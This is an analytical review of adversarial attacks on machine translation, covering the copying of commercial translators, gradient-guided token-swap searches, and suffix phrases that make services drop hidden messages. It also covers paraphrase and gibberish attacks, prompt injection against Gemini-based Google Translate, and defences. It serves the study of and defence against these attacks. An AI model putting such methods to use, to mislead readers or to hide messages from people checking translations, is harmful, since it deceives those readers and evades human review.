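*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* reviews eight cases from ATLAS and the research literature, including this one, and concludes that adversarial attacks are "less probable in most business contexts". Its simple cost model defines a company's risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. A robust model, trained to resist adversarial examples, can reduce that risk, but the training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, and the model usually makes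 more ordinary mistakes.

Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the company gives up for robustness. The paper assumes that every attack on the normal model succeeds. If an attack does no more damage than an ordinary mistake, and training costs nothing extra, the robust model is worthwhile only when

z < A × p

If normal accuracy is 95% and attacks make up 1% of inputs, the company can accept a loss of 0.95 percentage points. If only one input in a million is an attack, it can accept almost no loss.

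The answer changes if attacks do much more damage than ordinary mistakes, which the paper accepts can happen. Suppose one input in a million is an attack, but each attack does 10,000 times as much damage as an ordinary error. The same equation then allows a loss of about 0.94 points, nearly as much as in the first example. Most mistranslations do a company very little harm, but one that leads to an arrest could do a great deal. For translation, the result therefore depends on how common attacks are and how much more damage they do than ordinary errors, and nobody has measured either. The paper rates the likelihood and severity of each type of attack by judgement.

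The paper asks why an attacker would steal a model instead of building one. A stolen model is at best as good as the original, so the thief always lags behind. The thief also risks legal action. Copying every language pair separately would be expensive too. At Google's price for the WMT14 text, the roughly 5,000 attacks would cost about $64 million.

A thief could get much of the same coverage for less by translating between other languages through English. With 100 languages, that takes 198 copies, one into English and one out of it for each of the other 99. The data would cost about $2.5 million at the same price. These translations would be worse, since errors from both steps add up, and the thief would still need suitable text in every language. But a company could plausibly afford this, especially if it copied only the most profitable languages.

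The Nepali result is the strongest evidence against the claim that building a translation system is as easy as copying one. Researchers' systems trained on public data had scored 15.1, while a copy made with about two million queries scored 22.0. Matching Google without copying it would presumably have required better data, which is scarce for Nepali. The claim is more plausible for English to German, where anyone can download millions of human translations.

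The paper also treats the translation case purely as theft and recommends no countermeasure. An attacker who wants a copy only to find the service's errors does not care if the copy lags behind the service. In its general ratings, the paper classes attacks that trick a black-box model into errors as realistic, and it suggests defences such as customer registration and regular retraining.

It is harder to tell whether anyone has a motive. The paper points out that academics carried out the translation attack without malice, and that it is unclear who would carry out a real one. Wallace and colleagues answer that companies have already copied one another, and cite Google's 2011 accusation that Bing was using its search results. That example concerns search rather than translation, and Microsoft denied the accusation, as Google acknowledged in the title of its blog post. Zhao and colleagues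 describe more recent allegations that AI developers trained language models on the outputs of commercial rivals. Some of those claims are also disputed, but they concern the same method on a much larger scale. A company that had copied a translation service would have good reason to hide it, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

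## Using the copy to make the services mistranslate

In April 2020 Wallace and colleagues searched their English–German copies for inputs that caused bad translations, and tried those inputs on Google, Bing and Systran. They chose English to German because the services translate it well, so any success would be against good systems. A search can require running the copy many thousands of times, but only on the attacker's own computers.

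### Finding the right token to change

Inside a translation model, each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The attacker defines an adversarial loss, a number that is low when the copy makes the desired mistake, and then looks for the token replacement that lowers this loss the most. The direct method is to try every token in the vocabulary at every position. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens and a 25-token sentence, the copy would have to run 819,200 times to choose a single replacement.

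The gradient offers a shortcut. Let e be the embedding of the current token, e′ the embedding of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to e. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each number in e changes. If the loss kept changing at that rate all the way from e to e′, the loss after the swap would be

L(e′) ≈ L(e) + (e′ − e) · g

The raised dot is a dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The formula is a first-order approximation because it uses the slope of the loss and ignores any curve. The last term multiplies out to e′ · g − e · g. L(e) and e · g are the same for every possible replacement, so the attacker only needs to find the token with the smallest e′ · g.

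Suppose, with invented numbers, that each embedding has only two numbers and the gradient is (1, −2). The loss then rises as the first number grows, and falls twice as fast as the second number grows. The attacker compares three candidate tokens:

| Candidate's embedding | Dot product with (1, −2) |
|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.2) | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 |
| (−0.3, 0.6) | −0.3 − 1.2 = −1.5 |
| (1, 1) | 1 − 2 = −1 |

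The token at (−0.3, 0.6) has the smallest product, so it ranks first. If the current token is at (0.4, 0.2), its product is 0, so the approximation predicts that the swap will lower the loss by 1.5.

That prediction may be far off. The gradient is accurate only for tiny changes to an embedding, but the attacker has to switch to a real token, and the nearest one may be some distance away. Over that distance the slope can flatten or reverse. In the example, the token at (−0.3, 0.6) might lower the loss by only 0.2, and the token at (1, 1) by 0.7.

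The researchers therefore used the dot products only to make a shortlist. At each position they took the 50 tokens with the smallest products, ran the copy with each one in place, and computed the true loss. They kept the one swap with the lowest loss, calculated new gradients for the changed sentence, and repeated the process. For a 25-token sentence this takes 1,250 runs per swap instead of 819,200. They report that a shortlist of at least ten or so tokens was critical to strong results.

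### The four attacks

The researchers used this search for four attacks, which differ in their loss and starting text. The examples below all worked in April 2020, on sentences the researchers picked by hand.

A targeted flip changes one chosen word of the translation into another. The search starts from an ordinary sentence. The loss is the cross-entropy of the wrong word at the position where the copy writes the right one, so it falls as the copy gives the wrong word a higher probability. The search stops as soon as the wrong word appears. In one published example, Google correctly translated "I am going to die, its over 100°F, help!" into German. When the researchers changed 100 to 102, Google gave the temperature as 22°C (72°F), a mild day. In another example, a small edit to a sentence about feeling grey over Hong Kong's decision to join China made Systran write "froh" (happy) instead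 of "grau" (grey).

In the attack that the researchers call malicious nonsense, the attacker starts with a threat, such as "I will kill you", and records the copy's German translation. The search then replaces the English tokens while trying to keep the German the same. The loss is the cross-entropy of the original translation, so the search selects swaps that keep that translation likely, and it stops just before the translation changes. One result contained the words "tobobombier the Laaand", and Google translated the whole input as "Ich werde das Land bombardieren", or "I will bomb the country". The search rarely paraphrased the threat, though the researchers had expected that it might. Traces of the threat still survive in the nonsense, and a person might also guess at "bomb" and "land".

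The other two attacks are universal, meaning one phrase should work on any sentence. The search adds seven random tokens to the end of every sentence in a batch, then improves them. Each sentence has its own gradient, so the search averages the gradients before ranking the candidates. Suppose a second sentence had the gradient (−3, 0) in the earlier example. The average of the two gradients is (−1, −1), and the three products become −0.7, −0.3 and −2. The token at (1, 1), which was second best for the original sentence, now ranks first and helps with both.

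An untargeted universal trigger is a phrase meant to ruin the translation of the text it is added to. The loss is the negative cross-entropy of the original translation, so lowering it makes that translation less likely. The search on the copy of Systran found the German word "Siehe" ("see"), repeated seven times. When the researchers added this to "I heard machine translation is now superhuman", Systran produced German that begins "This year it's time again" and goes on to discuss manuscripts.

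The universal suffix dropper is a phrase meant to make a system omit both the phrase and the text after it. The loss is the cross-entropy of the original translation without the minus sign, so the search favors phrases that the copy leaves out of its translation. The phrase for Bing was a string of German words and fragments beginning "kostenfrei übrigens categories". The researchers placed it after two sentences about Donald Trump and followed it with "the secret code is HX532". Bing translated the sentences about Trump and left out both the phrase and the code.

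The attacks would suit different purposes. A flip could mislead people who read a web page in translation. Nonsense input would mostly embarrass the company, since somebody has to type it in, and a filter for ungrammatical English might well stop it. The suffix dropper could hide a message from anyone who checks posts in translation, while people who read the original would see both the message and the strange phrase in front of it.

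### How often the attacks reached the services

To find out how often the attacks work, the researchers tried flips and nonsense on 200 English news sentences from newstest2013, a dataset from the same translation competition as their training text. Each sentence's German translation contained at least one word with an antonym listed in Open German WordNet, a database of related words. For each flip, the researchers picked one such word at random and tried to turn it into its antonym.

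The search could pass this test without causing a mistranslation. If it changed "sad" to "happy" in the English, the copy would be correct to write "froh". To prevent this, the researchers did not let the search use the antonym or its listed synonyms.

The nonsense attack used the same 200 sentences. The results therefore show how far the search can scramble ordinary news without changing its translation, but not whether an attacker could do the same with threats.

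| Attack | Service | Success on the copy | Tokens changed | Transfer rate | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | Google | 87.5% | 10.1% | 22.0% | 19% |
| Flips | Bing | 79.5% | 10.7% | 12.0% | 10% |
| Flips | Systran | 77.0% | 13.3% | 23.0% | 18% |
| Nonsense | Google | 88.0% | 34.3% | 17.5% | 15% |
| Nonsense | Bing | 90.5% | 29.2% | 14.5% | 13% |
| Nonsense | Systran | 91.0% | 37.4% | 11.0% | 10% |

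The searches succeeded on the copies in 77% to 91% of cases. The flips required changing only about one token in ten, or two or three in a 25-token sentence. In the nonsense attack, the attacker wants to change as many tokens as possible, and the copies still gave the same translation with about a third of the original tokens changed.

Most of these inputs failed on the real services. The last column, which is not in the paper, multiplies the success rate on the copy by the transfer rate. For flips on Google, this gives 87.5% of 22.0%, or about 19%. An attacker trying to make the service reverse a chosen word in an ordinary news sentence would have had roughly a one in five chance with Google and about one in ten with Bing.

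These shares may be slightly too low. The flips worked on the copy of Google's system for 175 sentences, but 22.0% of 175 is 38.5, which isn't a whole number. All six transfer rates are multiples of 0.5%, as they would be if the researchers had divided by all 200 sentences instead of only the successful ones. In that case, the flips broke 22% of all inputs on Google, and about 25% of the successful attacks transferred.

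The small number of sentences also makes differences between services uncertain. The margin of error on Google's 22.0% is plus or minus about six points. The gap between Google and Bing on flips is probably real, but the gap between Google and Systran is meaningless. For nonsense, even the largest gap, between 17.5% on Google and 11.0% on Systran, could be due to chance.

These results don't support the idea that a copy with higher inter-system BLEU on ordinary news makes for a better attack. By that measure, Systran's copy was the closest to its service, followed by Bing's and then Google's. The transfer rates for nonsense run in the opposite order, and Bing has by far the lowest rate for flips. However, three services are too few to settle the question, and some may simply be harder to attack.

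### Results for the universal phrases

Wallace and colleagues tested each universal attack on only one service, because they had to check the results by hand and the search required more computation. They therefore have less evidence for these attacks than for the others.

They added "Siehe" seven times to the 200 news sentences and compared Systran's new translations with its original ones. The BLEU score between them was 5.46, so almost nothing of the original translations remained. The researchers say an intact translation followed by extra words would score 100. Extra words would lower an ordinary BLEU score, so the researchers presumably measured how much of the original translation survived.

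Adding seven random tokens, in two different versions, gave scores of 62.2 and 58.8. Random tokens left much more of the translation intact than the searched ones did, so the search accomplished a lot. But Systran's translations were also fragile in 2020, since seven meaningless tokens at the end of a sentence were enough to lower the score from 100 to about 60.

To test the suffix dropper, the researchers wrote ten harmless openings, such as "Earth is the third planet from the Sun", and ten messages, such as "i hid the gun" and "go to the docks at 5". They paired each opening with each message, with the suffix dropper's phrase in between, to make 100 inputs. In 76 of them, Bing dropped the phrase and the message or replaced them with punctuation.

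The 76% rate is much higher than for any attack in the table, but the 100 inputs are less varied than their number suggests. Every opening is a short encyclopedia-style statement, and every message is a few words long. Each opening appears in ten inputs, so if Bing tended to drop text after one of them, that would affect ten results. The researchers also don't report a comparison with random tokens for this attack. Bing might have dropped some of the messages after any random tokens, so it isn't clear how much of the 76% is due to the search.

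### What the copy adds

Similar models share some weaknesses, so the researchers tested whether an attacker could do as well without copying the service. They built attacks on a Transformer Big trained on the human translations in WMT14 rather than on Google's output. These attacks transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, which the researchers describe as about half as often as attacks built on the copy of Google.

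They don't say which attack they used. The nonsense attack fits best, because its transfer rate of 17.5% is almost exactly twice 8.8%, whereas the rate for flips is two and a half times that. They may instead have pooled the two attacks, whose rates average 19.75% on Google.

In this well-designed control, the two models had the same architecture and trained on the same English sentences, but one learned from human German translations and the other from Google's. Google's translations must therefore account for the difference in transfer. If the control used about as many sentences as the main test, the gap is also larger than chance would usually produce, though not by much.

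But the control doesn't show that the copy had to be a copy of Google. A model trained on Bing's output might also share more weaknesses with Google than a model trained on human translations does, because it too would have learned the plain German that machine translation produces. The researchers had copies of all three services, but they don't report trying the attacks from each copy on the other two services.

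The control also suggests that an attacker can get about half of the benefit without sending Google any text for training, since 8.8% of its attacks worked, compared with 17.5% for the copy. Someone who wants any embarrassing mistranslation, and can check results on a free web page, could download a public model and try twice as many inputs, which would be far less work than collecting 4.5 million translations. The copy is more useful to an attacker who needs a particular sentence to fail, or who can't make many attempts without being noticed.

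Other experiments suggest that attacks transfer poorly between models that did not learn from each other. *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase* (Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues at MITRE, 2022) tested eight public models that translate English into German, Czech or Chinese. The method rewrites a sentence in up to 1,000 ways using a collection of 2.3 million paraphrases, runs a model on each version, and picks the one that changes the translation most while changing the English least. It doesn't use gradients.

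They also set a stricter standard for success, under which an attack must damage the translation more than it damages the original sentence:

S = 1 + (relative drop in translation quality) − (loss of similarity in the source)

An attack succeeds if S is above 1. Suppose a paraphrase is 90% similar to the original sentence. If translation quality falls by 20%, S is 1.1 and the attack succeeds. If it falls by only 5%, S is 0.95 and the attack fails, because the paraphrase changed the source sentence more than it worsened the translation.

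Merkhofer and colleagues then tried the paraphrases they had chosen with each model on the other seven, which makes 56 pairs. In their most realistic setting, the attacker has no human translations, and the similarity scores for different languages are on a common scale. Here, by average S, the attacks succeeded on all eight models they were built on but transferred in only 2 of the 56 pairs. Many pairs had different target languages, but the researchers found no sign that attacks transferred better between similar languages or systems.

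Even in that setting, 35% of individual sentences had an S above 1 after transfer. An attacker who can see the results can keep the sentences that are mistranslated, so the attack doesn't have to work on average.

Attacks also transferred better when the researchers searched on several models at once. They chose paraphrases that did well against seven models and then tried them on the eighth, which succeeded for four of the eight models. An attacker with copies of Google, Bing and Systran could similarly look for inputs that fool all three copies. Wallace and colleagues searched on one copy at a time.

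### Counting only real mistranslations

S would be a poor measure for the Berkeley attacks. In the nonsense attack, the English changes a great deal and the German should not change at all, so S would count a perfect result as a failure. A flip may change only one German word, which hardly affects a similarity score even when it reverses the meaning. The question behind S still applies to flips, though, because the new German may be a fair translation of the changed English.

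Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, checked how often this happens. They ran the Berkeley flip attack on their own English–Chinese Transformer and counted a success whenever a chosen word disappeared from the Chinese. The attack succeeded on 45.59% of sentences. Using a bilingual dictionary, they found that in 67.71% of these successes the attack had also removed the corresponding English word. If "working" is no longer in the English sentence, a Chinese translation without it contains no error. The attack caused a real mistake in only about 15% of the sentences.

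This criticism applies only partly to the results on Google, Bing and Systran. Those attacks had to turn a word into its antonym, and deleting "sad" from an English sentence is not enough to make "happy" appear in the German. The ban on synonyms also ruled out the easiest way to pass the test without causing a mistranslation. But no list of synonyms is complete, so if the search replaced "sad" with a cheerful word that the database didn't link to "happy", the test would have counted a correct translation as a successful attack. Nobody can tell how often this happened without the original inputs. The temperature example passes either test, since 22°C is wrong for both 100°F and 102°F.

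Wu and colleagues also ran the attack under stricter rules. It could change any word except the chosen one, and it succeeded only if the Chinese contained none of that word's dictionary translations. They tested only words that the model had originally translated correctly. The flip attack still succeeded 34.47% of the time, so it does not depend on deleting the chosen word. Their own method, which searches for replacements at all positions together instead of swapping one word at a time, reached 72.91%.

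The altered sentences were often clumsy. Human judges rated 100 successful inputs from the flip attack and found 26% meaningful, 66% mediocre and 8% meaningless, so a reader of the English might notice that something was wrong with many of them. In all of these experiments, the attacker had full access to the model, so they don't measure how many of the better-made attacks would transfer to a commercial service.

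### Later versions of the attacks

Since 2020, researchers have mostly tried to make the altered inputs look more natural. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023), Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues inserted a chosen keyword into the translations of more than 75% of sentences while keeping each input sentence close to the original.

The suffix dropper had the most room for improvement, because anyone who reads English would notice its phrase. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *NMT-Obfuscator Attack*, replaced the phrase with a single word. Their search uses the gradient to find the 20 most promising words, then uses a language model (GPT-2) to pick the one that makes the whole text most fluent. It repeats these steps up to 100 times. In one example, adding the word "Although" before "the password is 1234, do not share it with anyone" made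 a public English–French model leave out the entire sentence.

They compared this method with the Berkeley suffix dropper, which they adapted to search for a new phrase for each sentence instead of one phrase for all sentences. They used five messages and three public set-ups. Two of the set-ups used Marian, a family of open translation models, for English to French and English to German. The third used mBART50, a multilingual model, for English to French.

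| Model | Berkeley suffix dropper | Single-word attack |
|---|---|---|
| Marian, English–French | 75% | 76% |
| Marian, English–German | 52% | 50% |
| mBART50, English–French | 71% | 71% |

The two methods succeeded about equally often, but the single-word inputs read much better. For Marian's English–French model, these inputs had an average perplexity of 105, compared with 194 for the Berkeley method's inputs. An automatic check for odd inputs is less likely to catch text with lower perplexity.

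Longer messages were harder to hide. The Berkeley method hid "I planted the bomb" from Marian's English–German model 76% of the time, but the longer message about the password only 13% of the time. Short messages may also have passed the test more easily. An attack counted as successful if the new translation was within five tokens of the original, so it could have succeeded even if the model translated "it's all fake". But the two translations were very similar on average, so the models probably did drop most of the messages.

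These rates come from models whose weights the attacker could see, so they are comparable with the 77% to 91% that Wallace and colleagues achieved on their copies, not with the 12% to 23% of flips that transferred. There is much less evidence for commercial services. Sadrizadeh and colleagues show one example on DeepL, where the word "this" between two pieces of text made the service leave out the second. *Translate your gibberish* (2023) reports wrong or offensive translations of nonsense from Google, DeepL and Yandex, using a method that needs no copy.

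*Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also replaced tokens according to the gradient, but concluded that modern translation models are "only slightly vulnerable". The disagreement may be partly about what counts as damage, because an attack can hide one short message or reverse one word and leave the rest of the translation as good as before.

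## Attacking translation services without a copy

When Wallace and colleagues built attacks on an ordinary translation model instead of a copy of Google, 8.8% of them still worked on Google. With a better method, an attacker might not need a copy. Three studies from 2022 and 2023 did not use one, and their results seem to conflict. TransFool fooled Google on about two-thirds of sentences, and a search for gibberish inputs produced absurd translations from three live services. But MITRE's paraphrase study found that attacks rarely carry over from one system to another. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted as a success.

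### Borrowing a public model

Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, give the attacker the weights of a public translation model, a human translation of each sentence under attack, and a few dozen queries to the victim per sentence. The attacker looks for an English sentence that reads much like the original but gets a very different translation. The search minimises a loss with three parts:

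L = L_adv + 20 × L_sim + 1.8 × L_LM

L_adv falls as the public model assigns a lower probability to the human translation. L_sim is the average distance between each original token and its replacement. L_LM is a language model's loss on the new sentence, which is low when the English is fluent.

Unlike the Berkeley search, which replaced one token at a time, TransFool shifts the embeddings of all the tokens slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves each one to the nearest real token. For most, that is the original token, so only a few words change. TransFool measures distance using the language model's embeddings, which place words with related meanings close together. The attacker sends each new sentence this produces to the victim. The search stops once the translation's BLEU score against the human translation falls to 40% of its original value, or after 500 rounds.

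The researchers used Marian as the public model and attacked mBART50 and Google Translate. They counted an attack as successful if it cut the BLEU score by more than half.

| Victim | Public model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| mBART50, English–French | English–French | 70.2% |
| mBART50, English–German | English–German | 66.8% |
| mBART50, English–Chinese | English–Chinese | 63.3% |
| mBART50, English–German | English–French | 63.9% |
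| Google, English–French | English–French | 67.8% |
| Google, English–German | English–French | 67.4% |

Examples built on an English–French model worked just as well on Google's German translation, so the attacker did not need a public model for the target language pair. For comparison, the researchers adapted two older methods, which succeeded on 37.2% and 23.5% of sentences on Google's French translation.

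TransFool is also cheap because it needs few queries. Against mBART50, it needed 23 to 36 per sentence, while a rival method that only replaces words and checks the result needed more than 1,200. At Google's price of $20 per million characters, an attack using 27 queries of 143 characters each would cost about 8 cents per sentence. Buying the training data for a copy would cost $12,803, enough to attack roughly 166,000 sentences this way. But TransFool sends the victim dozens of near-identical sentences in a row, whereas an attacker with a copy can do the whole search in private.

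### Searching with queries alone

In *Translate your gibberish*, Chertkov and three co-authors assume an attacker who has no model and can only send text and read the translation. They looked for strings of seven Russian letters that are not words but that a service turns into real English. The Russian alphabet has 33 letters, so there are about 43 billion such strings, and the researchers allowed themselves 1,000 queries per service. They scored each string w and its translation T(w) by

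P(w) = s(T(w)) − s(w)

where s is perplexity according to the language model GPT-2. P is lowest when the Russian is very improbable and the English is ordinary. A penalty rules out very short translations and those with symbols in them.

Without gradients, the search relied on samples. It started with a probability for every possible string, stored in compressed form because the full list would be too long. It drew 50 strings, got their translations, picked the five with the lowest P, and raised the probability of similar strings. It repeated this for 20 rounds, using all 1,000 of its queries. The researchers then used the 33 best strings as a new alphabet and searched for seven-string phrases in the same way, this time looking only for fluent English.

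The published results list the 33 best strings for each service. Google turned 30 of its 33 into English words or names, Yandex 16 and DeepL 13. The rest came out as gibberish in Latin letters, which is a reasonable way to handle a meaningless string. Google translated eleven strings as "Kommersant", a Russian newspaper that uses the letter ъ as its logo, and all eleven began with that letter. DeepL translated a few strings as English swear words, and a phrase made of seven strings as "Greetings from the Greetings Department of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs".

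The paper gives no success rate. The strings are the best of 1,000 attempts per service, and the researchers picked the example phrases by hand. The Google results came from an older version of the translator, and by publication they were no longer fully reproducible in current browsers.

Nonsense has no correct translation, so most of these results are embarrassing rather than misleading. The exception came when the researchers took fluent English that DeepL had produced from long strings of gibberish and used DeepL to translate it back into Russian. In some cases it returned a short, unrelated phrase, such as the Russian for "former employees of the company", and in one case it returned nothing. These are real mistranslations because the inputs were readable English. However, the attacker can't choose the resulting translation, whereas they could with the Berkeley flips and malicious nonsense.

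### A stricter test

The MITRE score S, which weighs damage to the translation against damage to the English, is a stricter test. In the hardest setting Merkhofer and colleagues report, without human translations, only 2 of 56 transfers passed.

| What counts as success | Attacker has human translations | Attacker has none |
|---|---|---|
| Any fall in translation quality | 56 of 56 | 56 of 56 |
| S above 1, raw scores | 31 of 56 | 9 of 56 |
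| S above 1, calibrated scores | 16 of 56 | 2 of 56 |

Calibration matters because similarity scores aren't comparable across languages. The researchers used chrF, which resembles BLEU but compares sequences of characters. They scored a headline about prostate cancer surgery against the first sentence of its article, in four languages. The English pair scored 0.89, the German 0.48, the Czech 0.96 and the Chinese 0.24, although the meaning was the same. With raw scores, an attack can push S above 1 by exploiting differences in scale between languages rather than flaws in the translator. The researchers corrected for this by replacing each score with the English score that was equally common among random pairs of text. They used the corrected scores to choose the paraphrases and to judge them.

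An attacker who has human translations can pick the paraphrase that moves the system's translation furthest from a correct one. Without them, the attacker picks the paraphrase that changes the translation most, which may only replace one mistake with another.

Most of the failures were narrow. In the hardest setting, the average S after transfer was between 0.95 and 1.00, compared with 1.04 to 1.20 on the systems the attacks were built for. The transferred attacks still made the translations worse, but by slightly less than they had changed the English. Paraphrases chosen on seven systems did better on the eighth, and human translations raised their successes from four of the eight systems to seven. Searching on several models probably works better because it finds sentences that are difficult for all of them rather than the quirks of one.

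In one example that fooled its original target, replacing "a" with "most" in "Prince Harry detonated a recently detected mine in Angola" produced a German translation meaning that Prince Harry last detonated in Angola. In another, adding a stray "'s" to a long sentence about The New York Times produced the German for "The Times is an American actress".

### Why the verdicts differ

TransFool compares the new translation with a human translation of the original sentence, so a change in the English lowers the score even when the victim translates it perfectly. Suppose a 12-word translation matches the reference exactly. The attacker changes the English words that correspond to the fourth and ninth words of the translation, and the victim renders both changes correctly. The translation still matches 10 of 12 words, 7 of 11 pairs, 4 of 10 triples and 1 of 9 runs of four:

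(10/12 × 7/11 × 4/10 × 1/9)^(1/4) ≈ 0.39

BLEU has fallen from 100 to 39, so this counts as a successful attack even though the victim made no mistake. Two words in 12 is about the share that TransFool changed on mBART50, which was 15% to 17% of tokens.

In some published examples, the attack changed the meaning of the source text and the system translated the changed text faithfully. One attack altered the digits of a fax number, and the Chinese translation reproduced the altered digits. In other examples, the system also made an error. TransFool changed "The most eager is Oregon" to "The most eager is Quebec", and the French translation named Quebec but left out "most eager".

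The mBART50 results also suggest that larger changes score higher on the measure. TransFool succeeded more often with Marian's gradients than with mBART50's own, although mBART50's own should have worked better. For English–French, it succeeded 70.2% of the time and replaced 17.1% of the tokens with Marian's gradients, compared with 60.7% and 10.6% with mBART50's.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues tested whether the damage was real by translating Marian's French back into English. On BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity that usually runs from 0 to 1, the result scored 0.81 against the input for original sentences and 0.73 for attacked ones. This suggests that the attacks did cause some errors. Another experiment allows a rough comparison with the MITRE test. When they used BLEURT instead of BLEU in the attack on Marian, translation quality fell from 0.73 to 0.32, while the altered English kept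 a similarity of 0.64 to the original. The MITRE formula then gives

S = 1 + (0.73 − 0.32)/0.73 − (1 − 0.64) ≈ 1.20

so TransFool would pass on average. However, the attacker had Marian's weights and human translations, and nobody had calibrated the English and French scores. The paper doesn't report the figures needed for the same calculation on Google.

| Study | What the attacker needs | What counts as success | Result |
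|---|---|---|---|
| Sadrizadeh and colleagues | Public model, human translations, 23 to 36 queries per sentence | BLEU falls by more than half | 68% of sentences on Google's French |
| *Translate your gibberish* | 1,000 queries per service | No fixed threshold | Real words from nonsense on all three services |
| Merkhofer and colleagues | Access to other translation systems | Translation suffers more than the English | 2 of 56 transfers from one system, 4 of 8 from seven |

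TransFool's results confirm that an attacker who will settle for any bad translation doesn't need a copy. But none of these three studies tried to cause the mistranslation of one chosen word, so TransFool's 68% on Google isn't comparable with the 22% of Berkeley flips that transferred to Google.

### Translators built on large language models

The systems in these studies were mostly dedicated translation models. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems. The search needed no access to them because it ran against Sentinel, a model that predicts how well systems will translate a source text. It uses gradients to pick token swaps, as the Berkeley search did, but keeps 50 versions of the text at once. In the paper's stronger method, a first round of swaps makes the text hard to translate, and a second makes it fluent again.

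They translated the results into five languages and measured quality with xCOMET, an automatic score from 0 to 1 that needs no human translation. The score fell by 0.13 for NLLB, an older kind of system built only for translation, by 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.09 for TranslateGemma, an open model from Google. Inputs built with gradients can therefore still make language models translate worse. But a much simpler method had more than half the effect. When the researchers asked a language model to replace two words in each text to make it harder to translate, the average score fell from 0.93 to 0.86, while the full search lowered it to 0.82.

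The search does not preserve a sentence's meaning, so these inputs would be a poor way to attack a particular sentence. "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." The evidence that translations got worse also comes mainly from automatic scores. Human judges rated only NLLB's output, and the average rating fell from 3.8 to 3.4 out of 5, with a margin of error of about 0.3 on each figure.

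*Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to rewrite English text so that it translates badly. During training, the model writes several versions of each text. A program translates them into Italian, estimates the quality of each translation, and rewards the versions whose translations score lowest, with extra rewards for good grammar and for staying close to the original in length and meaning. After training, the model can rewrite new text without querying any translator.

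On the competition texts used for training, the rewrites lowered the estimated translation quality from 0.63 to 0.48. On texts from the previous year's competition, which the model had not seen, the estimate fell from 0.74 to 0.54. Human judges also rated translations into German, which was not used in training, and the average rating fell from 56.5 to 41.3 out of 100. Training against two translators together worked better than training against either alone, which is consistent with the MITRE result for groups of systems. But the rewrites sometimes changed the meaning of the text, as when an attempt "to flog poshness to the little people" became a "shot at slumming it with the common folk". The translators were NLLB and a Helsinki model, both dedicated translation systems, so the experiment doesn't show how well the rewrites would work on a language model.

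The 2026 researchers built new inputs and did not rerun TransFool, the gibberish search or the MITRE paraphrases on language models. Someone would need to run those attacks on language models, ideally with human judges, to show directly whether they still work.

### Text that the translator obeys

General language models used for translation have a weakness that an attacker can exploit without any search. A dedicated translation model learns only to turn source sentences into translations, but a general language model receives the instruction to translate and the source text in the same prompt, so it may follow an instruction contained in the text. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

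In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024), Sun and Miceli-Barone studied how vulnerability to prompt injection varies with model size. They gave translation models questions preceded by a request to answer them instead of translating them. *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (Miceli-Barone and Sun, 2024) extended the test to every language pair in that year's main translation competition and added other forms of the request.

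Google Translate, a live service, had the same problem in February 2026. Google had moved it to Gemini models in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*, and users noticed that it sometimes answered a question in the text instead of translating it. *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduced this on 7 February. By 10 February, some commenters could not reproduce it, and one found that it depended on whether Google was detecting the source language automatically. According to Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026), switching from Advanced mode to Classic mode avoided the problem.

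These reports show that the failure happened, but not how often. The person typing the text usually knows what they asked for, so a chatty answer does little harm. The risk is greater when one person writes a text and another reads it in translation, because the writer could influence what the reader sees without the reader knowing. An imitation model would add little to this attack, since the attacker can write the request in ordinary language and test it directly on the service.

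### Defending against the inputs

A provider can try to block bad inputs regardless of how the attacker found them. The simplest defence is a fluency filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. It should catch strings of random letters and most of the Berkeley nonsense inputs. The gibberish search looks for inputs with high perplexity, which is what such a filter measures.

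A perplexity filter would miss fluent attacks. The texts that Kalikman and colleagues produced with their stronger method had an average perplexity of 68.5, slightly lower than the 69.3 of the originals. Human judges' average rating for grammar fell from 4.0 to 2.4 out of 5, so the filter would miss problems that are obvious to a reader. A grammar checker could do even worse. It found an average of 1.36 errors in the texts that Zogaj and colleagues rewrote, compared with 3.45 in the originals. A provider that rejected text for bad grammar would turn away more honest customers than attackers. People often need translations of messages with slang and spelling mistakes, and a useful service has to accept them.

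The provider could also translate each output back and compare it with the input, as Sadrizadeh and colleagues did. But their averages, 0.81 and 0.73, are close, and the scores of individual sentences probably overlap a great deal. The check also roughly doubles the amount of translation and can miss an error that the return translation happens to undo.

Neither check helps much against embedded instructions, because the text is fluent and a filter that blocked every instruction would also block exam papers, recipes and manuals. A provider can instead send the text to a dedicated translation model, as Google's Classic mode seems to do, but then loses whatever the language model does better.

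In adversarial training, the provider tries to fix the translator itself by generating altered sentences, pairing them with correct translations and adding them to the training data. Finding the correct translations can be difficult. If the alteration is a typo or a close synonym, the original translation is usually still correct. But if it changes Oregon to Quebec, reusing the original translation teaches the model to translate "Quebec" as "Oregon". Paying people to translate every altered sentence would avoid this but would be expensive.

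Adversarial training also covers only the kinds of attack the provider thought to generate. A model trained on small word swaps won't necessarily resist a seven-token suffix or an embedded instruction. Any retraining may still help for a while, because attacks depend on the details of a model. An attacker with a saved list of inputs would have to test them again, and one with a copy might have to update it.

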